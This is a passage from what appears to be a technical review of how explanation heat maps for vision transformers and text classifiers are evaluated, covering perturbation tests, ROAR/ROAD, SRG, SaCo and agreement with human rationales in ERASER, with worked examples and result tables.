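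Photographs with several labelled objects could directly test whether a map is specific to the class it explains, but only if each class is scored separately. *Deep Integrated Explanations* also uses COCO, a public set of photographs that often contain objects of several classes, but counts all the annotated objects in a picture as the correct region. A map for "dog" therefore loses points for leaving out the cat. A proper test would score the maps for "dog" and "cat" separately and treat the other animal as background each time, so that a method returning the same map for both classes could not score well on both.

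## What happens to an image classifier when the highlighted patches are removed?

Object masks can show whether a heat map highlights the object, but not whether the classifier used the object. Perturbation tests check this by hiding parts of the photograph and running the classifier again, so nobody has to mark the right evidence in advance.

### Masking pixels in order of their scores

Chefer and colleagues used a protocol that several later papers follow. For each of the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set, they computed a heat map and gradually masked the photograph's pixels, from 10% to 90%. At each stage they recorded top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the classifier's highest-scoring class is correct. They then calculated the area under the accuracy curve (AUC). A good heat map gives a small area when the highest-scoring pixels are masked first (positive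 perturbation) and a large area when the lowest-scoring pixels are masked first (negative perturbation).

Deletion and insertion scores are similar to these tests. Deletion removes the highest-scored pixels first, like positive perturbation, but usually tracks the probability of one class instead of accuracy. Insertion starts from an empty image and adds the highest-scored pixels first, so the probability should rise quickly. If both tests fill the hidden area in the same way, insertion produces the same images as negative perturbation, in reverse order. For example, both include the image that shows only the top-scored 20% of pixels. A good insertion score therefore adds little independent evidence to a good negative perturbation score.

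As in the comparison with object masks, the results depend on whether the map explains the predicted class or the true one. Suppose again that the model mistakes a dog for a wolf. With a map for "wolf", negative perturbation keeps the wolf-like evidence until the end, and the model probably stays wrong. If the map is for "dog", the evidence for the correct answer remains instead, and the model may switch to it. Class-specific methods should therefore do better when they explain the true class. In Chefer and colleagues' results, Transformer Attribution's negative score rose from 54.2 to 55.0 and its positive score fell from 17.0 to 16.0. Grad-CAM improved by half a point in each test, while LRP's scores hardly changed. Rollout and raw attention are class-agnostic, so this choice does not affect their scores.

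### The 2021 results on ViT-Base

The table shows Chefer and colleagues' results for the predicted class, in percent. The last column subtracts the positive score from the negative one.

| Method | Negative (higher is better) | Positive (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 43.49 | 41.94 | 1.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.52 | 34.06 | 7.46 |
| Raw attention | 45.55 | 23.99 | 21.56 |
| Partial LRP | 50.49 | 19.64 | 30.85 |
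| Rollout | 53.10 | 20.05 | 33.05 |
| Transformer Attribution | 54.16 | 17.03 | 37.13 |

Transformer Attribution leads in both tests, but its lead over rollout is only 1.1 points in the negative test and 3.0 in the positive one. Two pairs of methods rank in opposite orders in the two tests. Rollout beats partial LRP in the negative test but loses narrowly in the positive one. LRP beats Grad-CAM by 2.0 points in the negative test but loses by 7.9 in the positive one.

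The difference column is useful because the table has no random baseline. If the scores were random, both tests would mask pixels in a random order, so the two areas should be about equal. LRP's difference of 1.55 is close to zero, which agrees with its noise-like result against the object masks. If random masking gives an area of about 42 or 43, as LRP's scores suggest, then removing Grad-CAM's lowest-scored pixels hurt the classifier at least as much as removing random ones.

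Wolf and colleagues later applied the same protocol to a small vision transformer. Transformer Attribution scored 48.1 in the negative test and 15.4 in the positive one, compared with 43.5 and 20.6 for rollout and 40.8 and 20.7 for raw attention. Its lead over rollout was larger than on ViT-Base. On Vision Mamba, the counterpart of Transformer Attribution scored 51.3 and 11.4. These maps probably rank the pixels better for their model than the transformer's maps do for theirs, because the negative area was larger and the positive area smaller. If Vision Mamba were only more robust to masking, both areas would be larger.

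### AttnLRP, PA-LRP and BiCAM

Bakish and colleagues compared AttnLRP with PA-LRP, their version that adds relevance for position, on three sizes of DeiT. Scores are again AUC in percent.

| Model | Class explained | Negative, AttnLRP | Negative, PA-LRP | Positive, AttnLRP | Positive, PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Base | Predicted | 52.2 | 55.0 | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| DeiT-Base | True | 47.5 | 50.2 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
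| DeiT-Small | Predicted | 50.7 | 53.5 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| DeiT-Small | True | 45.1 | 47.9 | 9.8 | 8.5 |
| DeiT-Tiny | Predicted | 43.8 | 50.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| DeiT-Tiny | True | 37.5 | 42.6 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

PA-LRP wins all six negative tests but loses three of the six positive ones, by at most 1.2 points. This is consistent with PA-LRP's maps covering more of the object, which keeps the object intact for longer under negative perturbation. AttnLRP's sparser maps can be just as good at picking the few patches whose removal lowers accuracy most. The positive scores on DeiT-Tiny also leave little room for a difference, because an area of about 3 means that accuracy fell almost to zero early in the test. PA-LRP leads in all six rows, by 1.5 to 5.5 points, when the positive score is subtracted from the negative one.

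Both areas shrink here when the map explains the true class, whereas Chefer and colleagues' negative scores rose or stayed the same. Bakish and colleagues probably also changed what the curve measures. A curve of agreement with the model's original prediction starts at 100%, while a curve of agreement with the true label starts at the model's accuracy, which is lower. So "predicted" and "true" scores from different papers may not be comparable, even for the same model.

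In 2026, Su and Luo tested BiCAM, their signed method, by setting the 196 patches of ViT-Base to zero one at a time. They reported the difference between the two areas as a faithfulness score. They compared BiCAM with methods including AGCAM, an earlier method that also combines attention with class gradients.

| Method | Lowest scores first (higher is better) | Highest scores first (lower is better) | Difference, ImageNet | Difference, VOC photographs with several classes |
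|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.474 | 0.205 | 0.269 | 0.148 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.514 | 0.174 | 0.340 | 0.403 |
| AGCAM | 0.530 | 0.161 | 0.369 | 0.427 |
| BiCAM | 0.548 | 0.165 | 0.382 | 0.463 |

On ImageNet, BiCAM scores best when the lowest-scored patches are removed first, and AGCAM is slightly ahead when the highest-scored patches are removed first. Class-specific maps matter more on VOC, where photographs contain several kinds of object. Rollout trails Transformer Attribution by 0.07 on ImageNet but by more than 0.25 on VOC, because it cannot separate the target object from its neighbours.

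Su and Luo's results also show that mask overlap and faithfulness can move in opposite directions. Raising the softmax temperature from 2 to 3 lowered BiCAM's overlap with the VOC masks from 0.370 to 0.206 but raised its removal score from 0.463 to 0.490. They kept the temperature at 2, which gave the better overlap.

### LibraGrad on a model without attention

Mehri and colleagues also combine the two removal orders into one score, on which random attributions get about 50. On MLP-Mixer-L, plain Gradient×Input scored 61.8 when it was used to explain the predicted class and the score was based on accuracy. LibraGrad's corrected gradients raised this to 79.3. In the researchers' average over four image datasets, the correction had improved the same method by only about one point.

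Other methods on MLP-Mixer gained much less. A version of Grad-CAM rose from 64.1 to 67.8, and HiResCAM, which is like Grad-CAM but doesn't average gradients over positions, rose from 56.1 to 56.7. Ali and colleagues' LRP rules scored 67.3. These results support LibraGrad's claim that it works on other architectures, but they don't test its rule for attention, because MLP-Mixer has no attention layers.

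### Why the removal order can change the ranking

Positive perturbation mostly tests the top of the ranking, because the order of the remaining pixels makes no difference once the classifier has failed. Negative perturbation tests whether the lowest-scored pixels are unnecessary and whether the few left at the end are enough for a correct answer.

These questions differ when a photograph contains redundant evidence. Suppose a photograph has five patches: a beak, two wings, some sky and a branch. The classifier recognises the bird if the beak or both wings are present. The table shows how many patches must be removed before the classifier fails.

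| Ranking, from highest score to lowest | Highest scores removed first (fewer is better) | Lowest scores removed first (more is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Left wing, beak, right wing, sky, branch | 2 | 4 |
| Beak, sky, branch, left wing, right wing | 4 | 5 |

The upper ranking scores better when the patches with the highest scores are removed first, because this quickly removes both ways of recognising the bird. When the patches with the lowest scores are removed first, the lower ranking scores better, even though it places sky and a branch above the wings, because the beak stays until the end and is enough by itself to recognise the bird.

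Integrated Gradients showed such a reversal in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024), which compared ten methods on three vision transformers and three image collections. It ranked best on all three measures that removed the highest-scored pixels first, and worst on the one that removed the lowest-scored pixels first. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) found a related pattern on two convolutional networks, where the output under Integrated Gradients fell fastest at the start and then levelled off. The review connects this with adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that mislead a network. A few pixels can confuse a classifier even if it doesn't normally rely on them.

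The material that replaces the removed pixels can also reverse a ranking. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff compared Integrated Gradients, LRP and plain saliency in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (2024). When they removed the highest-scored regions first and filled the gaps with pieces of other training photographs, Integrated Gradients ranked first and saliency last. When they filled the gaps with a diffusion model, which generates plausible image content, LRP ranked first and Integrated Gradients last. When they removed the lowest-scored regions first, the two fillings produced the opposite results. Researchers who use only one removal order and one filling can therefore get either ranking.

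### Masked images are unlike the training data

Perturbation tests share a weakness with the masking methods. Accuracy may fall partly because a masked photograph looks unusual, not only because evidence is missing. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) demonstrated the problem by adding random masking to a comparison of attribution methods on VGG-16, a convolutional network. It concluded that the output falls both because information is lost and because the remaining pixels are isolated.

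Wu and colleagues found the same problem on vision transformers. They gave each pixel a random score, and on some established removal measures the resulting maps did better than partial LRP, Transformer Attribution or AttCAT. The way the masked pixels are spread out may explain part of this. Masking a random 10% of pixels removes about 26 of the 256 pixels in every patch and so damages all 196 tokens, while masking a compact region of the same size damages only about 20.

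A classifier's response to masking also depends on how it was trained. Blücher and colleagues tested two versions of ResNet50, a convolutional network, that differ only in their training. With constant-coloured patches over much of the photograph, the standard version soon stopped predicting the correct class, while the version trained with heavy image alterations still predicted it with high confidence. They also cite evidence that blank patches can push a model towards particular classes, such as "checkerboard". A difference in AUC between two classifiers may therefore reflect how well they handle blank patches rather than the quality of the heat maps.

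Blücher and colleagues measured this effect without any attribution method by removing regions at random and recording the model's output for the original class. A slow fall in this output means that the model can still interpret the altered images. They then varied the design of the test and measured the spread of the results by the interquartile range. The method of filling the removed regions had the largest effect (0.188), followed by the number of regions (0.074), the model (0.055) and the shape of the regions (0.037).

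The same heat maps on the same classifier can get very different scores depending on the test procedure. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) reports a deletion score of 0.411 for RISE on ResNet50 but 0.256 with its own variant of the test.

### Retraining the classifier

In ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, the tester masks the top-scored pixels in both the training and test photographs, trains a new classifier on the masked training photographs, and measures its accuracy on the masked test photographs. Because the new classifier was trained on masked images, a drop in accuracy cannot be due to the masks looking unfamiliar.

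The main drawback of retraining is the amount of computation, since each attribution method needs a new classifier at every masking level. Testing ten methods at nine levels would require training 90 classifiers and computing heat maps for all the training photographs. Retraining also tests a different classifier from the one the heat map explains. If the original relied on a bird's beak, a classifier trained without beaks can learn to use the wings. Its accuracy then stays high, so a faithful map gets a poor score.

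The shape of the mask can also reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right. A good heat map highlights the object, so removing the highlighted patches leaves a hole on the left for one class and on the right for the other. The retrained classifier can then infer the class from the hole's position, so its accuracy does not fall and ROAR gives the good map a bad score.

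Rong and colleagues express this with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity says about another. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the photograph after masking and filling. Then

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate the retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the information in the shape of the mask. The last term can offset the second, but it becomes zero if the mask can be recovered from the filled image. This happens if every removed pixel has a special value that marks it as missing.

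### Filling the gaps so that the mask is hard to see

Rong and colleagues' solution, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours with a linear formula and adds a little noise, so that the mask's edges are harder to detect. If x′ contains almost no information about M, the last two terms in the equation nearly cancel. They found that they could then skip the retraining without significantly changing the results, which saved up to 99% of ROAR's computation. The rankings also depended much less on the removal order.

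ROAD still fills in removed pixels crudely, and a blurred region the size of a bird can reveal the bird's outline. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) tested how much the shape of the mask still matters by blurring heat maps or replacing each score with the highest score nearby. These operations don't use the classifier, so they can't add information about how it works. Yet both lowered accuracy under ROAD in most comparisons, which counts as a better result when the highest-scored pixels are removed first. A method can therefore score better just because its maps are smoother, as it can when maps are compared with object masks.

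A diffusion model fills the removed patches more realistically than a grey square does, but it needs far more computation and generates the filling from the visible surroundings. If a mask covers a boat on a lake, the model might paint another boat, and the classifier's answer would not change even though the mask removed the right evidence. The model might also paint something that belongs to a different class. Blücher and colleagues suggest averaging over several fillings as a possible remedy, but ten fillings would take ten times as much computation.

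### Dropping the tokens altogether

With a vision transformer, the tester does not have to fill the gap with a grey square, because self-attention can run on any number of tokens. The tester can delete the tokens of the removed patches and pass on the rest with their original position vectors. The softmax then distributes attention among the remaining tokens. The tester cannot delete patches this way with a convolutional network, because its filters need a complete grid.

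Blücher and colleagues mention token dropping, citing 2022 work by Jain and colleagues, but describe it as specific to certain models. Relying on it would rule out direct comparisons with convolutional networks, and Swin would need changes because of its attention windows and merged patches. The test can only remove whole patches, so it can't check the finer detail in a pixel-level gradient map. Token dropping also doesn't fully solve the original problem, because a model trained on complete sets of 196 patches has never had to classify a photograph from 40 of them, and the positions of those 40 still show the shape of the mask.

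### Combining the two removal orders

Blücher and colleagues accept that every filling is artificial and try to cancel its effect. Their symmetric relevance gain (SRG) subtracts the area for positive perturbation from the area for negative perturbation. With r for the area under the curve when regions disappear in a random order, this is

$$\text{SRG}=\text{AUC}_{\text{neg}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{pos}}=(\text{AUC}_{\text{neg}}-r)+(r-\text{AUC}_{\text{pos}})$$

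The two terms in brackets measure how far the heat map beats random removal in each order. If a filling disrupts the classifier's predictions, r is low, so positive perturbation has little room to do better than random, but negative perturbation has plenty. If the filling has little effect on predictions, r is high and the reverse is true. The sum is informative in both cases. Blücher and colleagues report consistent rankings across 40 combinations of filling, region type and model.

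SRG requires twice as many classifier runs as a test with one removal order, but far less compute than retraining. SRG also doesn't show why a map scored well. In the bird example, a map that finds all the alternative evidence and a map that finds one sufficient patch could have the same SRG, although a user would learn different things from them. Methods can also be ranked consistently but incorrectly, because every run still uses artificial images.

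### Including the size of the scores

All these tests use only the order of the scores. A map that scores the beak 100 and the sky 1 gets the same result as one that scores them 1.1 and 1, although the gap between beak and sky is far larger in the first map. Wu and colleagues object to this and to cumulative removal. The tester removes the sky only after the bird is gone, so the test doesn't measure how much the sky matters by itself.

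Their alternative is the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo), which works as follows:

1. Sort the pixels by score and divide them into K groups of equal size, from highest to lowest. Wu and colleagues mostly use ten groups.
2. Add up the scores in each group to obtain its salience s(G).
3. Replace the pixels of one group with the photograph's mean value, leave all the others in place, and record the drop in the predicted class's probability. Repeat this for every group.
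4. Compare every pair of groups. If the group with the higher salience causes a drop at least as large as the other group does, add the difference between their saliences to the total. Otherwise, subtract it.
5. Divide the total by the sum of all the differences.

SaCo lies between −1 and 1 and should average zero for random scores. Suppose three groups have saliences of 6, 3 and 1 and cause drops of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. The first group causes a larger drop than the other two, as expected, which adds the salience differences of 3 and 5. The second group causes a smaller drop than the third despite its higher salience, which subtracts their difference of 2. SaCo is therefore (3 + 5 − 2)/(3 + 5 + 2) = 0.6.

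Wu and colleagues use a photograph of a linnet, a small finch, to illustrate how SaCo differs from older measures. They removed pixels cumulatively according to Transformer Attribution, raw attention and random scores. In each case, the probability of "linnet" had dropped by more than 0.9 once the top 30% of pixels were gone, so all three maps scored similarly high on the older measures. On SaCo, Transformer Attribution scored high, raw attention lower and the random map near zero.

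The ImageNet results below are averages over ViT-Base, the larger ViT-Large and DeiT-Base.

| Method | SaCo, 5 groups | SaCo, 10 groups | SaCo, 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic attention | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| AttCAT | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 |
| Partial LRP | 0.463 | 0.307 | 0.228 |
| Rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Raw attention | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
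| Integrated Gradients | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.179 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.166 | 0.114 | 0.100 |
| Ali and colleagues' LRP rules | 0.054 | 0.016 | −0.020 |
| LRP | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

Both LRP methods are practically indistinguishable from random scores, and no method comes close to 1. Ali and colleagues' rules scored well above random in Mehri and colleagues' test on MLP-Mixer, so it would be premature to dismiss them on this evidence. Wu and colleagues also tested what improves attention-based maps. Multiplying last-layer attention by its gradient raised SaCo from 0.184 to 0.378, while combining the attention of all layers without gradients raised it only to 0.245.

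SaCo measures something that the older tests largely miss. Its rank correlation with four established removal measures was only 0.18 to 0.22, while those measures had an average correlation of 0.48 with each other. But a low correlation doesn't show which measure is more accurate, and SaCo's rankings also depend on the number of groups used. Transformer Attribution ranks above AttCAT with ten groups but clearly below it with twenty.

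Removing one group at a time also has the same weakness as occlusion. If the beak and the wings fall into different groups and either is enough to recognise the bird, removing one group changes little, and SaCo may penalise a map for scoring both highly. SaCo's use of score sizes is also questionable, because many methods were not designed to produce scores on a meaningful scale. If the three groups in the example had saliences of 36, 9 and 1, their order and the measured drops would be the same, but SaCo would rise from 0.60 to 0.77.

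## Do the methods find the words people mark as reasons for a sentiment label?

For text, the counterpart of an object mask is a rationale, the words a reader marked as the reason for a label. A rationale also separates evidence for one label from evidence for the other, whereas an object mask shows only where the object is. In "The plot drags, but the acting is superb", a rationale for the positive label would include "superb" but not "drags". Agreement with rationales still measures only plausibility.

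### How annotators marked the film reviews

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combines seven text datasets with human rationales into a benchmark. One of them, Movie Reviews, has 1,600 reviews for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. Half are positive and half negative, and the average length is 774 tokens. The reviews come from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb) and date from before 2002. All have a clearly high or low rating, but most still mix praise, criticism and plot summary.

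The rationales come from two rounds of work with different instructions. In the first, described in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) asked annotators to mark the words and phrases that would tell someone to see the film or not to see it. Annotators had to mark enough to support the label convincingly but did not have to mark everything, and they could skim plot summaries. One of the researchers marked 1,800 reviews this way, averaging 8.55 phrases per review.

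The remaining 200 reviews, which had no rationales, became ERASER's test set. DeYoung and colleagues hired two annotators to mark all the evidence in them. They also collected exhaustive rationales for 50 validation reviews, which show how much the first round left out. The first-round rationales cover 9.35% of the training text, while the exhaustive ones cover 19.1% of these 50 reviews. The exhaustive rationales contain more phrases per review (about 12, compared with 9), and the phrases are longer (12.8 tokens on average, compared with 7.7).

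Annotators differ considerably in how much they mark. In a separate test with four people, Zaidan and colleagues found averages between 5.0 and 11.4 phrases per review. About 91% of the phrases from the person who marked the fewest overlapped with a phrase that someone else had marked, but this person marked only about 40% of what the most thorough annotator found. People therefore tend to agree on the most obvious evidence but not on how much else to mark. Occasionally they disagree about which label a passage supports. One annotator marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason for a positive label, and another marked part of the same passage as a reason for a negative one.

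### Three ways to score one review

Let k be the number of tokens that a method selects, m the number that the annotator marked, and h the number that appear in both sets. Precision is the share of selected tokens that the annotator also marked, and recall is the share of marked tokens that the method found. F1 combines the two:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{h}{k},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{h}{m},\qquad F_1=\frac{2h}{k+m}$$

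In the positive review "The plot drags, but the acting is superb and I laughed a lot", with each word treated as one token, an annotator might mark the six words in "acting is superb" and "laughed a lot" as reasons for the label. If an attribution method scores "superb", "laughed", "drags" and "acting" highest, and these four words count as its rationale, the annotator also marked three of them. Precision is 3/4, recall is 3/6, and F1 is 0.6.

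DeYoung and colleagues also score whole phrases, counting a selected phrase as a match if its token-level IoU with a marked phrase exceeds 0.5. In the example, the method selects four isolated words. Each of the three correct words covers only a third of a marked phrase, so none match and the phrase-level F1 is 0. Selecting "acting is superb" and "drags" instead would give the same token F1 of 0.6, but one of the two selected phrases would match one of the annotator's two, for a phrase-level F1 of 0.5.

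The third score, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), uses the whole ranking, so it needs no cut-off. A common way to calculate it is average precision, as for pixels. The marked words are in positions 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 and 8, so the average precision is (1 + 1 + 3/4 + 4/6 + 5/7 + 6/8)/6, or about 0.81. Moving "drags" to the top of the ranking would lower it to 0.67 but leave the token F1 of the top four words at 0.6.

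Token F1 and phrase-level F1 can rank systems in opposite orders. DeYoung and colleagues tested a model that first selects words and then classifies the review from those words alone. Training it on human rationales raised its phrase-level F1 from 0.012 to 0.124 but lowered its token F1 from 0.322 to 0.285. A method that selected every word could match the higher token F1. If the annotator marked a fifth of a review, that method would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.33.

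Human annotators do much better than this. On 96 reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator's rationale with the majority vote for each token and found an average token F1 of 0.80, which is roughly the highest score a method could reasonably reach.

### The 2021 experiment on BERT

Chefer and colleagues used the ERASER reviews to test Transformer Attribution on text. They trained BERT-Base on the 1,600 training reviews, then used each attribution method to explain the correct label for the 200 test reviews. They took each method's top 10 tokens as its rationale, then its top 20, and so on up to 80. They used fixed numbers of tokens because a score threshold could favour some methods over others, which is a problem in the comparison with object masks.

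Transformer Attribution had the highest token F1 at every number of selected tokens. Chefer and colleagues published the scores as curves without a table, so the ranking is easier to read than the size of the lead. Every method's F1 rose as more tokens were selected, mostly because of how F1 is calculated. Suppose BERT reads 500 tokens of a review and the annotator marked 100 of them. The table shows the F1 for three levels of precision.

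| Precision of the selected tokens | F1 with 10 tokens | F1 with 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (random selection) | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| 100% | 0.18 | 0.89 |

Ten tokens can cover at most a tenth of the marked text, so even a perfect selection scores only 0.18, the same as 80 tokens chosen at random. Adding a token raises F1 on average if the chance that the annotator marked it is greater than half the current F1. A method's F1 can therefore keep rising even as the tokens it adds become less likely to be marked. F1 also cannot differ much between methods when few tokens are selected, so the curves are most informative towards the right.

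The test should favour class-specific methods, because the rationales contain only evidence for the correct label. Rollout and raw attention are class-agnostic, so they lose precision whenever they highlight criticism in a positive review. This makes the reviews a better test of class-specificity than ImageNet-Segmentation, and could also explain part of Transformer Attribution's lead. Like the image comparison, this one left out masking methods such as LIME.

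### Gradients and masking against human rationales

DeYoung and colleagues included LIME in their comparison. Their classifier passes BERT's token vectors to an LSTM with a single attention layer on top. Attention weights found the marked words with an AUPRC of 0.417, compared with 0.385 for gradients, 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random scores. LIME was barely better than random on this test, but it came first when the researchers removed the top-scored words and measured how far the prediction fell. The good result for this single attention layer may not carry over to the attention inside BERT.

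Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) ran a broader comparison in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They tested gradient methods, occlusion, LIME and Shapley sampling, which estimates Shapley values from a limited number of random orders. They used three kinds of classifier (BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network) and three datasets (the film reviews, tweets with sentiment labels, and sentence pairs where the model decides whether one follows from the other). They trained five copies of each classifier from different random starting points and averaged the results.

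Agreement with human rationales was one of five criteria. Two others were faithfulness, tested by masking words, and how well the scores predicted the model's confidence. The last two were whether similar internal activations led to similar explanations, either for two models given the same text or for two texts given to the same model.

The table shows the agreement for BERT on the two sentiment datasets, measured as mean average precision. Gradient methods return one number for each entry of a token's vector. Atanasova and colleagues reduced these numbers to one score per token, either by averaging them or by taking their L2 norm.

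| Method | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.079 | 0.573 |
| Occlusion | 0.091 | 0.710 |
| Gradient×Input, average | 0.118 | 0.620 |
| LIME | 0.127 | 0.745 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.168 | 0.716 |
| Saliency, average | 0.187 | 0.725 |
| Gradient×Input, length | 0.193 | 0.774 |

Random scores do well on tweets because the annotators marked about half the words, compared with about 7% in these film reviews. Gradient×Input agrees best with the annotators on both datasets, but only when the score is the length of the vector. The researchers estimate that Shapley sampling took about 4,500 times as much computation as Gradient×Input on the film reviews.

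Choosing between average and length matters more here than choosing among several of the methods. Averaging gives the same ranking as the usual Gradient×Input formula, which sums the values. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between tokens. Cancellation between positive and negative values may also be part of the reason. A token with entries 3 and −3 has an average of 0 and a length of 4.2, while a token with entries 1 and 1 has an average of 1 and a length of 1.4, so the two measures rank them in opposite orders. Saliency, which normally uses absolute values and so avoids cancellation, had almost the same agreement with either measure (0.187 and 0.188).

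However, the length is never negative, so it can't separate evidence for the label from evidence against it. It still matched the annotators' choices better than the signed version did, which suggests that much of the score comes from finding opinionated words, whether or not they support the label.

Atanasova and colleagues also applied the methods to untrained networks with random weights. For BERT on the film reviews, agreement fell to between 0.075 and 0.086, about the level of random scores, so the agreement depends on what BERT learned. For the LSTM, however, Gradient×Input scored 0.110 on the trained network and 0.107 on the untrained one, both clearly above random, so nearly all of its agreement with people came from something other than learning. One possible reason is that an LSTM may respond more strongly to certain parts of a text, and annotators may have marked more words there.

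High agreement also did not guarantee a good result in the masking test, where a smaller area under the performance curve is better. For BERT on the film reviews, masking words in the order given by Gradient×Input (length) produced an area of 50.2, compared with 49.3 for random masking. On tweets, the same method did better than random masking, with 37.0 compared with 56.5. Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient methods are the best choice overall, but they base this on an average of all five criteria. For BERT on the film reviews, random scores had a higher average than either Shapley sampling or occlusion.

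In both comparisons, gradients find the marked words in film reviews better than LIME does, but the scores are on different scales. DeYoung and colleagues used the exhaustive rationales, while Atanasova and colleagues tested on reviews from the first round. This largely explains why random scores get 0.259 in DeYoung's comparison and 0.079 in Atanasova's. Gradients get 0.385 in DeYoung's, about 1.5 times the random score, and 0.193 in Atanasova's, about 2.4 times, so the lower number is arguably the better result.

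### Evidence outside the marked words

When annotators mark only some of the words that support a label, a method loses precision for selecting the others. Suppose a review contains 20 words of equally good evidence and the annotator marked only 10. A method that selected all 20 would have a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. This problem affects Atanasova and colleagues' results more than those of the 2021 experiment, whose test set had exhaustive rationales.

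Chefer and colleagues' experiment has a different gap, because their BERT model reads at most 512 tokens and so misses at least a third of an average review. The missing part is often the end, where many reviewers give their verdict. If the tester counts marked words that BERT did not read, no method can find them, so every method's recall comes out too low. If the tester leaves them out, the scores cover only the evidence in the first part of the review. Chefer and colleagues also left ERASER's question-answering and entailment tasks for later work because of the token limit. DeYoung and colleagues avoided the limit by passing long reviews through BERT in pieces and letting the LSTM combine them.

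Rationales also include words that carry no sentiment. *Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008) collected rationales for 100 reviews from six more people and built a statistical model of how annotators mark text. One part of the model represents their tendency to mark informative words, and the other represents habits such as finishing a phrase or joining two nearby phrases. Under this model, an annotator may mark "is" in "acting is superb" only because it lies between two informative words. Token F1 still counts a miss if an attribution method leaves that word out. This favours methods that spread their scores over neighbouring words, much as object masks favour smooth heat maps.

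A classifier can also rely on words that no annotator would mark. Zaidan and colleagues tested this with a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, whose only input was which words appeared in a review. Removing the marked phrases from the training reviews made it less accurate on complete test reviews, so the phrases contained much of the useful evidence. But training it on the marked phrases alone lowered its accuracy even further. Part of that loss may come from training on short fragments and testing on whole reviews. Still, the unmarked text clearly helps to predict the label, and BERT could use it too. A faithful heat map would then highlight unmarked words and score lower, as with the boats and the water.

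Some researchers have used tasks where the right evidence is less a matter of judgement. Arras and colleagues used subject-verb agreement. In "The reviews of the film were", for example, the plural "reviews" determines the verb, not the singular "film" beside it. They explained the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms, and one of their measures was how much of the positive relevance fell on the subject. Because the rules of grammar determine which word should matter, an annotator does not have to decide how much evidence is enough. But the model may still have used another clue, such as a second plural noun, and, as with Abnar and Zuidema's verb task, a method that does well on agreement may not do well on sentiment.

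## What happens to a sentiment classifier when the highlighted words are removed?

Word-removal tests check whether the classifier used the marked words, which agreement with human rationales cannot show. Patch removal does the same for images.

Most of these tests use four public datasets in which every text has a positive or negative label. SST-2 consists of single sentences from film reviews, while IMDb has 50,000 complete reviews. Yelp Polarity covers restaurants and other businesses, and Amazon Polarity covers products. Han and colleagues found that BERT-Base was least accurate on SST-2, at 92.4%, compared with 93.0% to 95.6% on the other three. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that many SST-2 sentences contain negation or irony.

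### Scoring one sentence

Suppose a classifier gives "The acting is superb, warm and funny" a 0.95 probability of being positive. An attribution method scores "superb" highest, then "funny", then "warm". The probability falls to 0.60 without "superb", to 0.40 without "superb" and "funny", and to 0.30 without all three.

AOPC is the average drop in probability. With p₀ for the original probability and p_k for the probability after k removals,

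$$\text{AOPC}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_0-p_k)=\frac{0.35+0.55+0.65}{3}\approx 0.517$$

The log-odds score averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new and the original probability:

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln\frac{p_k}{p_0}=\frac{-0.46-0.87-1.15}{3}\approx -0.83$$

Despite its name, the log-odds score compares probabilities. It gives more weight to changes in probabilities near zero. A fall from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the probability by only 0.01 but lowers its logarithm by 0.69. When the highest-scored words are removed first, a good heat map has a high AOPC and a strongly negative log-odds score. When the lowest-scored words are removed first, both should stay close to zero.

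In ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues used comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which score the top words together as a single rationale. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability from removing the whole rationale, here 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop from keeping only the rationale, and lower is better. If "superb warm funny" alone gets a probability of 0.93, sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02. When evidence is redundant, a rationale can score well on one metric and poorly on the other, and the same can happen with the two removal orders for images.

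### Adding words to an empty text

Ali and colleagues' 2022 comparison used two versions of the test. The generation test starts with an empty text and adds the highest-scored words first. The pruning test starts with the full text and removes the lowest-scored words first.

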